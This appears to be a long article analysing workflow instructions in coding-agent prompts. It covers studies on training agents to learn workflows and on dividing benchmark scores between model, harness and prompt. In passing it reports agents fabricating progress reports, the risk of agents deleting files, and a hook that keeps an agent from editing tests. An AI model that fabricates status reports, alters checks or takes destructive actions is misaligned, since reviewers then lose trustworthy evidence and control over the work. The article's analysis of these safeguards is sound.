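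The cut applied only to some models. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from the newsletter The Product Compass, gives word counts for prompts captured from Claude Code. The prompt for Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on, a cut of 69%, and to 514 with it off, a cut of 81%. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received a full prompt of 2,094 words, apparently because Anthropic judged that they still needed the rules.

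The shorter text saves very little money. Removing 2,172 words cuts roughly 2,900 tokens per request, or 145,000 over a run of 50 requests. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for cached input on Fable 5.1, so this would save about four cents. A large saving would have to come from agents taking fewer steps, and Shihipar gives no figures on that.

"No measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations measure. Hidden tests don't grade comments, so they can't show whether the new rule on comments works better than the old one. Evaluations can also miss rare accidents, such as deleted files, which Shihipar mentions as one of the outcomes the original guardrails were meant to prevent. If removing a line caused such an accident in one run out of 1,000, an evaluation of 500 runs would have only a 39% chance of including one, and a benchmark that grades only the final patch might not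 detect it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and doesn't publish the prompts or the number of runs. Its advice is mainly to remove repeated instructions, unneeded examples and irrelevant tools, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of deleting a workflow. They are compatible with the gains from GPT-4.1's reminders, since three short reminders can help a weaker model even if a long, repetitive prompt hurts a stronger one.

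### What the current guides advise

Both companies now advise developers to prescribe fewer steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired outcome, the success criteria and the stopping conditions, and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". It explains that older prompts often specified too much because earlier models needed help to stay on track, and that the same detail can make a newer model's answers mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.

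Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, favours a general request to think thoroughly over a handwritten plan for the model's reasoning, but recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. For work that spans several context windows, it recommends having the model write tests before it starts the work.

The advice on checking work varies most between models. The table below also draws on Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. A subagent is another model instance that the main agent starts to do part of the job.

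| Model | Maker's advice on checking code | Evidence in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | test rigorously and many times | no separate score for testing |
| GPT-5.5 | run the most relevant tests and other checks after a change | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | limit testing on small changes, because the model already tests thoroughly | observed behaviour, no figures |
| Claude Opus 5 | delete instructions to verify the work | "no loss in quality", no figures |
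| Claude Fable 5 | on long runs, check at set intervals with fresh subagents | subagents "tend to outperform self-critique", no figures |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | let the model check as it likes, but limit the tests it commits | no measurable change in success, no figures |

The trend is towards fewer instructions to test, except for Fable 5 on long runs, where an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. In its general guide, Anthropic still recommends asking the model to verify its answer against stated criteria, except with Opus 5. It describes this as a reliable way to catch coding errors. An operator who switches to Opus 5 may therefore have to delete a line that was useful with the previous model.

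Anthropic's teaching material for Claude Code still contains explicit procedures. In Anthropic's course *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a bug fix starts with a failing test. Claude writes the fix only after it has confirmed that the test fails for the expected reason and the test has been committed. A hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, prevents Claude from editing the test. The course also recommends a line in CLAUDE.md that requires Claude to run the tests before reporting a task complete and to show the output.

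That line serves a different purpose from the advice for Opus 5, though the two seem to conflict. The Opus 5 guide covers whether asking the model to verify its work improves the work, while the course also covers giving a person evidence that the work is finished. A model that tests without a reminder may still not show a reviewer the output.

### Keeping or deleting a procedure

The argument for deleting procedures is strongest for general instructions that apply to every task. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* argues that filling a prompt with task-specific instructions doesn't scale across many tasks. A procedure that suits a difficult bug can waste time on a typo. The problem may grow as models follow instructions more closely, because they ignore fewer of the bad ones. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to AGENTS.md files and skills than earlier models, and that conflicting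 guidance may make it stop early. It strongly recommends auditing those files and skills.

Reports from individual users support both cutting and adding instructions. One user, writing in The Product Compass, had Fable 5 review 166 instruction files, deleted rules that seemed designed for weaker models, and found the results better. A later Product Compass piece on Opus 5 argues that this model "needs more instructions, not fewer". Its author kept eight blocks of rules, each written after a repeated failure, such as one telling the model to take low-effort, reversible steps without asking permission. Neither account includes a controlled comparison. Both are consistent with keeping a rule if it corrects a mistake the current model makes, which is close to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6.

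Operators also have reasons to keep a procedure that doesn't raise the success rate. Someone who reviews dozens of patches a day can work faster if every run produces the same evidence in the same order. Some rules reflect company policy, such as requiring approval before an agent writes to an external system. An instruction can also convey a fact about the project. Willison often starts a session with a four-word request to run the tests first. He thinks agents already tend to run tests, but they learn from the request that a test suite exists and have to find out how to run it.

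Auditing is probably the best reason for workflow instructions. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result from the same session, and says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A benchmark that grades only patches would not measure this benefit. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code similarly recommends having Claude show the test output and the command that produced it, because reading the evidence is faster than repeating the check.

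If a step has to happen every time, Claude Code's Stop hook can keep the agent from ending its turn until a check passes, although the harness lets the agent stop after eight consecutive blocks. Anthropic recommends splitting a task into separate model calls when a developer needs to inspect intermediate results or enforce a sequence. With either method, an operator can delete the paragraph about that step from the prompt without losing the step.

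For everything else, OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same evaluations. This helps locate a harmful deletion, but small losses can accumulate unnoticed. A single run of 500 tasks can't reliably detect a loss of one point, so ten deletions that each lower the score by a point could all go undetected and together lower it by ten. The operator should therefore keep the original prompt and compare it with the final version over repeated runs.

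## Workflows that models learn in training

If an agent still tests its work after an operator deletes the instruction to test, it probably learned to do so in training. Open training reports describe two ways developers can teach a workflow. They can train a model to imitate runs in which another model followed the workflow, or they can reward runs that pass tests, which makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that helped. Few of the reports include a test of the finished model without the workflow instructions, so it is usually unclear how much of the workflow the model has learned.

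### Imitating another model's runs

The first route has four steps:

1. A developer gives a strong model, the teacher, a large set of bugs and a prompt with a workflow.
2. The harness records each run as a trajectory.
3. The developer runs the tests on each patch and usually discards the trajectories whose patches failed.
4. The developer fine-tunes a new model, the student, to predict the teacher's reasoning and commands at each step. Tool outputs stay in the context, but the student doesn't have to predict them.

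The third step checks the patch but not whether the teacher followed the procedure, so the student also learns from runs in which the teacher skipped the reproduction script but still fixed the bug.

With s and q again for the system prompt and the task, and hᵢ for everything before step i, the student's training minimises

L = −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, q, hᵢ)

where aᵢ is what the teacher wrote at step i. If every training example contains the same s, the student can reduce L by following s more closely or by taking the same steps whatever the prompt. The training data don't favour either, so the developer has to run the student without s to find out which it learned. If the developer removes s from the examples, the student has to take the steps without being told.

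In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) gave both the teacher and the student model a five-step prompt nearly identical to SWE-agent's. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts to fix bugs, most of which the team had created by breaking working code, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The team kept at most three successful runs per bug, 5,016 in all, and fine-tuned the student, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, on them. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%.

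In a side experiment that is more informative about workflows, Yang and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller student, each on 259 trajectories. The first copy learned from runs in which the bug reports were written like ordinary GitHub issues. The second learned from runs in which the report contained a failing test and its output, so the teacher had little reason to write a reproduction script. The prompt for both copies included an instruction to write such a script, but on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the first tried to reproduce the bug in 379 runs and the second in only 127.

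Changing the training runs changed this behaviour by 50 percentage points under the same instruction. The students seem to have copied the teacher's behaviour rather than followed the prompt. Training may also explain why Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for almost every task and GPT-5.2 for almost none under the same ordinary prompt. The second student solved 7.3% of the tasks and the first solved 7.7%, a difference well within their margins of error, though Yang and colleagues attribute it to the missing scripts.

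Yang and colleagues report no runs of their student models without the workflow or in another harness. *Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training of Devstral-small, reports no such runs either. The team collected runs in OpenHands, tested the patches, and fine-tuned the model first on a broad selection and then on the runs that passed their strictest filters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it further on its own attempts. The report doesn't include the prompt used for the collected runs, and the team did all its own evaluations in OpenHands. For a later version, they added various artificial harnesses to the training data to help the model handle unfamiliar ones.

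*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected 107,185 trajectories, most of them in mini-SWE-agent and about 12,000 in OpenHands. It also used failed runs for training, which most teams don't do. The teacher model reread each failed run, knowing how it ended, and estimated at key steps how likely the agent had been to succeed. Within these runs, the student model learned only from the stretches where the estimate was rising, which were mostly navigation and early diagnosis. The student could therefore learn how to look for a bug without also learning the teacher's failed attempt to fix it.

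### Rewarding patches that pass the tests

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. The developer has it try each task several times, tests the patches and gives each attempt a reward r. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), attempt i then gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

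Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and writes a reproduction script in four of the attempts. Three of the attempts with a script pass the tests, but only one of those without does. Each successful attempt then scores +1 and each failed one −1. The scores add up to +2 for the attempts with a script and −2 for those without, so the model becomes more likely to write a script. If two attempts in each group had passed, both sums would be zero. They would also be zero if the model had written a script in all eight attempts, however many passed.

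So this training strengthens the steps that are more common in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task. With only eight attempts, it can also strengthen a useless step by luck. A workflow in the prompt can help by making the model try steps it would otherwise rarely take, but if the model then takes them every time, there are no attempts without them to compare, so the model can't learn whether they help. The method also can't teach a model to leave correct code alone if every training task needs a patch. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that this explains action bias.

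Sun and colleagues trained an agent this way with the eight-phase OpenHands workflow in its prompt. The agent can open a branch for a subtask and later replace the branch's history with a short summary. The main reward came from the tests. The team also penalized poor use of the context, but none of the penalties concerned testing. After training on 740 tasks, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.2% to 58.0%, and its average number of tool calls per task rose from 73 to 97.

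The model may make the extra calls because it learned to work more thoroughly, or because it became better at carrying out the eight phases. Running the trained agent without the phases would help to separate these explanations, but the team reports no such run. On a web research benchmark, the untrained model answered 47.8% of the questions with the team's four-phase prompt and only about 8% with the benchmark's default prompt. The two prompts may have differed in more than their workflows, but the results show that this model's performance can depend heavily on its prompt.

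Peng and colleagues object that a reward based only on tests gives a lucky patch the same score as a carefully checked one. They added a reward from a model judge that scores the whole run on seven criteria. Six of the criteria, which carry 85% of the weight, concern how the agent checked its own work, for example whether its tests were relevant to the issue. The average judge score rose steadily during training, and the agent reached 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

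Another version of the agent reached 69.3% without the judge. Its reward combined the test results with a signal for writing what a larger model would have written. The two scores differ by only two tasks out of 500, so rewarding verification directly did not clearly raise the score. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that writing more or fewer tests hardly changed how many tasks agents solved. The better-checked patches might still be easier for a person to review.

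### Prompt distillation

Prompt distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2021 under the name context distillation, to make a chat model act as though it had just read a long prompt of sample conversations. A frozen copy of the model, π₀, sees the prompt. The copy in training, π, doesn't, and it learns to match the frozen copy's predictions by minimising

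L = KL( π₀(· | s, q, h) ‖ π(· | q, h) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training a coding agent this way would make the workflow the model's default. The operator would no longer pay to resend the text, and summarizing the history couldn't remove the workflow, but the operator also couldn't edit it. The method copies the prompt's effects without checking whether they help, so it would preserve a harmful instruction as faithfully as a useful one.

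Peng and colleagues used a related method in which a student model generates its own trajectories and a larger teacher model scores every token. This raised the student's score from 61.4% to 66.1% without any reward for passing tests. The same procedure would be a form of prompt distillation if the workflow were included only in the teacher's prompt.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran a similar test with planning. They had GLM-4.7, a strong open-weight model, work in Claude Code, first writing a plan and then carrying it out. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder 30B on 576 successful runs and tested the fine-tuned model with and without a request to plan first. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

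| Harness | Untrained, no plan | Untrained, plans first | Trained, no plan | Trained, plans first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

In Claude Code, the trained model did better without a plan than the untrained model did with one. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the trained model had internalised planning. They may be right, but they did not train a comparison model on GLM-4.7 runs without a planning phase, so the gain might come from imitating a stronger model in Claude Code, whether or not its runs included plans.

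They also trained a copy on the planning phases alone, and it solved 53.8% of tasks without a plan. They took this as evidence that it had learned the general conventions of planning. But these phases averaged about 25 turns per task, and planning in Claude Code can involve a lot of exploration, so the copy may only have learned to find its way around a repository with Claude Code's tools.

The gains were much smaller in the two harnesses that the model hadn't seen in training. Without a plan, they were 1.6 and 3.8 points, compared with 10 in Claude Code. If outcomes vary between runs as much as Kimi's did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, neither of the smaller gains is significant. Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points, but they compare a trained model that plans with an untrained model that doesn't. The gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points when the untrained model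 also plans.

### A general habit, memory of the tasks, or a fit to one harness

When an agent tests its work without being told, training could be responsible in three different ways.

The model may have learned a general habit of checking patches, for any bug in any harness, because checking helped during training.

A model may remember the benchmark's tasks. The tasks, their fixes and many trajectories of earlier agents are public, so a model could recognise an issue and repeat the steps that other agents took. If it remembered only the fix, it would probably test less.

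Or the student model may have adapted to one harness. If it was trained on thousands of runs in OpenHands, it may associate testing with OpenHands' tools and message formats, and not test when these change.

Deleting the workflow from the prompt doesn't separate these explanations, since all three predict that the agent will keep testing. An experimenter would also have to change the tasks and the harness, one at a time:

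| Explanation | Old tasks, training harness | New tasks, training harness | Old tasks, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General habit | tests | tests | tests |
| Memory of the tasks | tests | stops testing | tests |
| Fit to one harness | tests | tests | stops testing |

The new tasks should come from private repositories or from bugs reported after the model's training data ends. The new harness must contain no workflow text, and the experimenter should first check that the harness can read the model's tool calls. In each condition, the experimenter should count how often the agent runs a script that fails before the fix. Real models will probably show a mixture, with testing becoming less common in one column rather than stopping.

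Memorization is unlikely to explain the difference between the two SWE-smith students. They started from the same model, and Yang and colleagues kept all 12 SWE-bench repositories out of the fine-tuning data. But both students worked in SWE-agent, so their behaviour could still be specific to that harness.

Devstral-small provides some evidence against a narrow fit to the training harness. Its developers collected its first training runs in OpenHands, yet it went through all four phases in most of the SWE-agent runs where Liu and colleagues gave it no plan. However, Liu and colleagues probably used a later version that had trained on more harnesses, because its score under the standard plan was far above the 46.8% that Rozière and colleagues report for the first version. The tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, so the model may have remembered them from training.

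Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, make the best case that models learn general habits in training. They rewarded a model for the share of target checks it passed, and gave it nothing if it broke a test that had passed before. The model then improved on six other benchmarks in three harnesses, including from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On tasks that it newly solved, it avoided earlier mistakes such as testing only the cases its code already handled. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and most of their evidence is about scores rather than how often the model tested its code. Still, memorizing one benchmark or fitting to one harness would be unlikely to produce gains on all six.

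Other results show that gains from training can depend on the harness. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test of the 32B SWE-smith model on writing single methods in Django. In SWE-agent, it beat the model that Yang and colleagues had trained it from, but it didn't without the harness. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also found limited transfer between harnesses, according to Thangarajah and colleagues.

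Thangarajah and colleagues tested four other fine-tuned models in several harnesses. The models scored 21 to 25 points higher than before fine-tuning in OpenHands, and 6 to 30 points higher in mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode, the results ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 17. The one loss occurred because OpenCode couldn't parse most of the model's tool calls, a problem of syntax rather than workflow.

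Fine-tuning can't be the only reason a model scores lower in a new harness. The paper attributes the differences between harnesses to fine-tuning, on the grounds that models score about the same in every harness before fine-tuning. But Qwen3-32B, one of the models it tested without fine-tuning, solved 29.0% of tasks in OpenHands and only 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. All three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B kept a larger share of their OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent than the original did.

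The actions in the training runs also affect what transfers. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained models on the simple task of finding a function in a repository. Removing the file-editing steps from those runs caused a large drop in scores on 50 easy SWE-bench tasks. This suggests that a student model partly learns the mechanics of working as an agent, and the resulting rise in its score could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better workflow.

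Memorised fixes can also reach a model through its prompt. Thangarajah and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-Coder plans that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for each task, and its score rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. They attribute the whole gain to the quality of the plans. But Sonnet could explore the code before writing a plan, so the plan could include the location of the bug and even the fix. If Sonnet had memorised the fix in training, the plan would have given it to the weaker model.

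### Lita's case against workflows in benchmark prompts

Dai and colleagues suspect that workflows in benchmark prompts leak knowledge about the tasks. They also object that these workflows constrain an agent's actions and tool use. They compared Lita, which prescribes no workflow, with OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. Lita-mini is a version of Lita that gives the model only a terminal, as mini-SWE-agent does. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

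| Model | OpenHands | Lita | mini-SWE-agent | Lita-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.0 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 55.2 |

From these results and those on other benchmarks, Dai and colleagues propose an "Agent Complexity Law", according to which the gap between simple and elaborate agents shrinks as models improve. They measure the gap as

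P_rel = (P_simple − P_complex) / P_complex

where P is the share of tasks solved. For Lita against OpenHands, this is −27% with GPT-4.1 and about −8% with Claude Opus 4, which fits the law. For Lita-mini against mini-SWE-agent, it goes from about −50% with GPT-4.1 to −8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but then widens again to −18% with Opus 4. Five models from two companies are also too few to establish a law.

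The scores are uncertain. Dai and colleagues took the best of four runs for Lita, which inflates its scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 67.6% for Lita with Opus 4 and 64.9% with Sonnet 4. By those figures, Lita would almost match OpenHands on Opus 4.

mini-SWE-agent beat Lita-mini with all five models, by 4 to 20 points. This is what one would expect if its workflow helps, and it makes the authors' suspicion of such prompts more reasonable. But the two also differ in their other rules and in how the model issues commands. Dai and colleagues didn't delete the workflow from either of the other harnesses, so they haven't shown that it caused the gap.

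"Leak" also seems too strong a word for the mini-SWE-agent workflow, because advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it applies to almost any bug and contains no information about a particular task. The concern is more serious if someone has repeatedly revised a prompt to raise its score on one benchmark, because the prompt may then fit that benchmark's tasks better than other work. Testing the prompt on new repositories would show whether it does.

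Removing the workflow from the prompt doesn't make the comparison between models fair either. A model fine-tuned on OpenHands runs may have learned much of the OpenHands workflow, while a model without such training has nothing comparable. A benchmark without workflow instructions would then favor the first model for having learned in training what the second could have been told in its prompt. Running every model with and without the workflow in its prompt would show how much each depends on the written instructions.

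## Dividing a benchmark score between model, harness and prompt

A workflow instruction may help one model a lot and another only a little, because the second already learned the workflow in training. This makes it hard to say how much of an agent's score comes from the prompt. In the invented example below, two models attempt the same benchmark with and without a workflow instruction, and nothing else changes.

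| | Without the workflow | With the workflow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which already works this way | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| Model B, which doesn't | 50% | 58% | +8 |

The average gain is 4.5 points, but the two models' gains differ by 7 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the model. Adding a third model could therefore change the average.

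Suppose a company switches from model B to model A and adds workflow instructions to the prompt, and its score rises by 21 points. If it counts the prompt first, the prompt contributed 8 points and the model 13. If it counts the model first, the model contributed 20 points and the prompt 1. Both accounts are arithmetically correct. Averaging them would be a bookkeeping convention and wouldn't tell the company what either change does alone.

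Researchers often report shares of variance instead of points, but these shares depend on which models and prompts they compare. In this example, the model accounts for 89% of the variance between the four scores, the workflow for 7% and the interaction for 4%. If model A had scored 52% and 53% instead, the workflow would still add 1 and 8 points, but its share would rise to 58% because the models' scores would be closer together.

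### What a leaderboard can separate

Leaderboards rarely include runs that differ only in the prompt, but they do list some models in several harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used this overlap to divide the differences between agents into parts attributed to the model, the harness and the particular pairing of the two. He analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. In his analysis, the agents are the test takers and the 500 tasks are the questions.

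If p is the probability that an agent solves a task, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + harness + pair − difficulty

The first three terms add up to the agent's ability. An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. The pair term covers what the general effects of the model and the harness don't explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in the overlapping runs, 53%, with EPAM's agent, but GPT-4o solved only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

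Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and their pairing for 9%. This split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a model appears only in its maker's harness and that harness runs nothing else, only the sum of their effects can be estimated. For example, if the sum is 2, effects of 2 and 0 fit the data as well as effects of 0.5 and 1.5. The software still splits the sum, but it relies mostly on its assumptions about how much models and harnesses typically vary.

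Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two harnesses and every harness has at least two models. The shares were 81% for the model, 14% for the harness and 5% for the model-harness pair. With only ten models and ten harnesses, the intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the harness. The harness interval still includes the earlier figure of 38%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and harnesses overlap much more, the harness accounted for 8%, with an interval of 4% to 14%.

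The harness's share fell mainly because the models in the smaller set differ more from each other. The variance between models tripled from 1.66 to 5.11, in squared units of the equation's scale, while the variance between harnesses only fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The harness still matters in the smaller set, where moving from an average harness to one that is a standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a middling task from 50% to about 72%.

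The equation has no term for the prompt, because Bulut counts prompts as part of the harness. An instruction that helped every model equally would add to the harness share. An instruction that helped only some models would also add to the pair share, which already contains luck and any unrecorded differences between runs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of 1,886 releases of five coding agents, found that their makers often change the instructions without documenting why, so two runs with the same harness name may have used different prompts.

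The shares also don't predict what would happen if someone changed the harness, since teams choose models and harnesses together. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu and colleagues fitted a simpler statistical model to the same leaderboard, with one number for each language model and one for each harness, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in scores. But they had 20 scores and effectively 16 free parameters, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The fit is therefore weak evidence that interactions between model and harness are small, and Bulut notes that the same team found significant interactions in six of nine direct comparisons.

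### Why the harness can explain 14% or 0.3%

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report much smaller shares in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. After repairing or removing faulty tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the remaining 642 tasks. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness 0.36%. The other 65% was unexplained.

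Dan and colleagues divided up the variance in 5,778 individual results, each a success or a failure, whereas Bulut divided up the variance in agents' overall abilities after separating out task difficulty. Most of the variance in the individual results arises because some tasks are harder than others or because a particular run is hard to predict. Of the 3.3% that concerns the agents, the model accounts for 80%, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%. That is close to Bulut's result for overlapping runs, although the two studies measure variance on different scales.

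A tiny share of the variance in single results can correspond to a useful effect. In the invented example, the workflow raises model B's score from 50% to 58%. It explains only

0.04² / (0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 0.6%

of the variance in that model's individual results, where 0.04 is half the difference and 0.54 is the average score. Yet an operator with 1,000 similar bugs would get 80 more fixes.

The harness also affected some models more than others, which the overall share of 0.29% doesn't show. The gap in success rate between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so they had little room to improve. Token use can vary even when success rates are similar. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but its success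 rates in the two differed by only 1.6 points.

Adding another source of variation to the analysis changes every source's share of the variance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed results from several benchmarks and attributed about 33% of the variance to task difficulty and 26% to differences between benchmarks. A study of one benchmark can't include differences between benchmarks as a source.

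The choice of models and harnesses can even reverse the ranking of their shares of the variance. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three lightweight models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In a simple decomposition of the 18 scores, the harness accounts for 56% of the variance, the model for 10% and the particular pairing of the two for 34%. The three models had similar average scores, between 32.5% and 43.5%. The harnesses ranged from a fixed repair pipeline to open-ended loops, and their averages ranged from 24.7% to 53%. Each combination was run only once, so some of the pairing's share is luck. But the scores typically differ by about 9 points from what separate model and harness effects would predict, more than ordinary variation between runs should produce.

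### What changes along with the prompt

A difference in score between two harnesses isn't necessarily caused by their prompts. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent recommend almost the same workflow, yet Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 57 of Zhao and colleagues' tasks in mini-SWE-agent and only 22 in SWE-agent. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 49 in mini-SWE-agent and 51 in SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, 95% of Qwen's failed runs got stuck or exhausted their budget, so tools and stopping rules are a more likely explanation for the gap than the recommended steps. Zhao and colleagues also used different limits in different harnesses and adjusted some of them during the evaluation.

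*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction with a smaller Qwen3-Coder model, which solved 63 of 413 issues in mini-SWE-agent and 102 in SWE-agent. Knowing the workflow text would not have helped predict either result.

Changing the tools usually means changing the prompt as well, since the prompt explains how to use them. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* compared a set of file and search tools with a bare command line. Both prompts contained the same five-step workflow, but the instructions around it differed, and the file tools came with automatic checks after each edit. On SWE-bench Verified, switching from the tools to the bare command line lowered Mistral-Medium-3.5's score from 68.6% to 45.4% but raised the score of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 from 65.8% to 69.4%. The paper acknowledges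 that these are effects of the whole interface.

An instruction can also refer to a tool that isn't available. In some of Zarzycki's runs, Codex included an instruction to edit files with `apply_patch` but didn't provide that tool. Given the same instruction and the same rejection of the first call, gpt-oss called the missing tool again in 91.5% of runs and Qwen in 7.7%.

Zarzycki also divided up the variation in behaviour, as others do with scores. The share of actions spent on planning varied most between harnesses, while the shares spent on editing and reading varied most between particular pairs of model and harness. This suggests that a harness can make different models plan more, but the harnesses differed in their tools and rules for continuing as well as their prompts, so the instructions may not be the cause.

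Context handling can have a large effect even when the task, tools and model stay the same. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a context limit of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks with a harness that ended a run as soon as its history filled the context, and 72 with a version that shortened old tool outputs and responded to repeated failures. With a limit of 262,144 tokens, the gap nearly disappeared. The comparison did not fully separate the harness from the prompt, because the second version also added text telling the model to change its approach when it was stuck.

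A harness's stopping rules are easy to confuse with a prompt's instructions about stopping. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried mini-SWE-agent on *AUTOLAB*, a benchmark in which agents spend hours improving working code, for example by making it faster. Models tended to submit too early, so the team wrote a new prompt with a six-step workflow and a warning not to submit at the first pass. With that prompt, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 in mini-SWE-agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.21 in the Pi harness, at about a fifth of the cost. The comparison doesn't include mini-SWE-agent with its original prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the prompt and how much from the harness.

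*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks in three harnesses, keeping the system prompt, which included a playbook for test-driven work, largely the same. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the reported tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. That factor is probably too high, because the figures for Goose, which reported the fewest tokens, work out to only about 750 tokens per turn for one model. This is hard to reconcile with resending a growing history at every step. The other two harnesses, which reported tokens in a more comparable way, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

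### A planning component that helped only the weakest model

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also contains the closest real counterpart to the invented example. It tested four models on SWE-bench Verified with and without a planning component, keeping the other tools, the context handling and the limits the same.

| Model | Solved without planning | Solved with planning | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
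|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Planning raised scores by an average of 1.7 points across the four models, but only the smallest model gained. Its score rose by 11.6 points, while the other three models had losses that could be noise. Testing for an interaction between planning and model requires comparing the effects directly. The effects on the smallest and largest Nemotron models differ by 13.6 points. Even if planning had changed the outcome on 30% of tasks for both models, the standard error of that difference would be only about 3.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

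The trajectories suggest why the effects differ. The smallest model ended 68.6% of its runs without editing any file when it didn't plan, compared with 27.8% when it did. The 550B model and Mistral nearly always edited a file with or without planning. For these two models, planning mainly reduced how much they checked their work afterwards, which lowered their costs by about 30%.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt, because the component combined instructions with a tool for updating the plan, a reminder to create one, and a copy of the current plan before every later step. The smallest model may have kept working because of the instructions, or because the harness kept showing it an unfinished list.

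### An experiment that isolates the prompt

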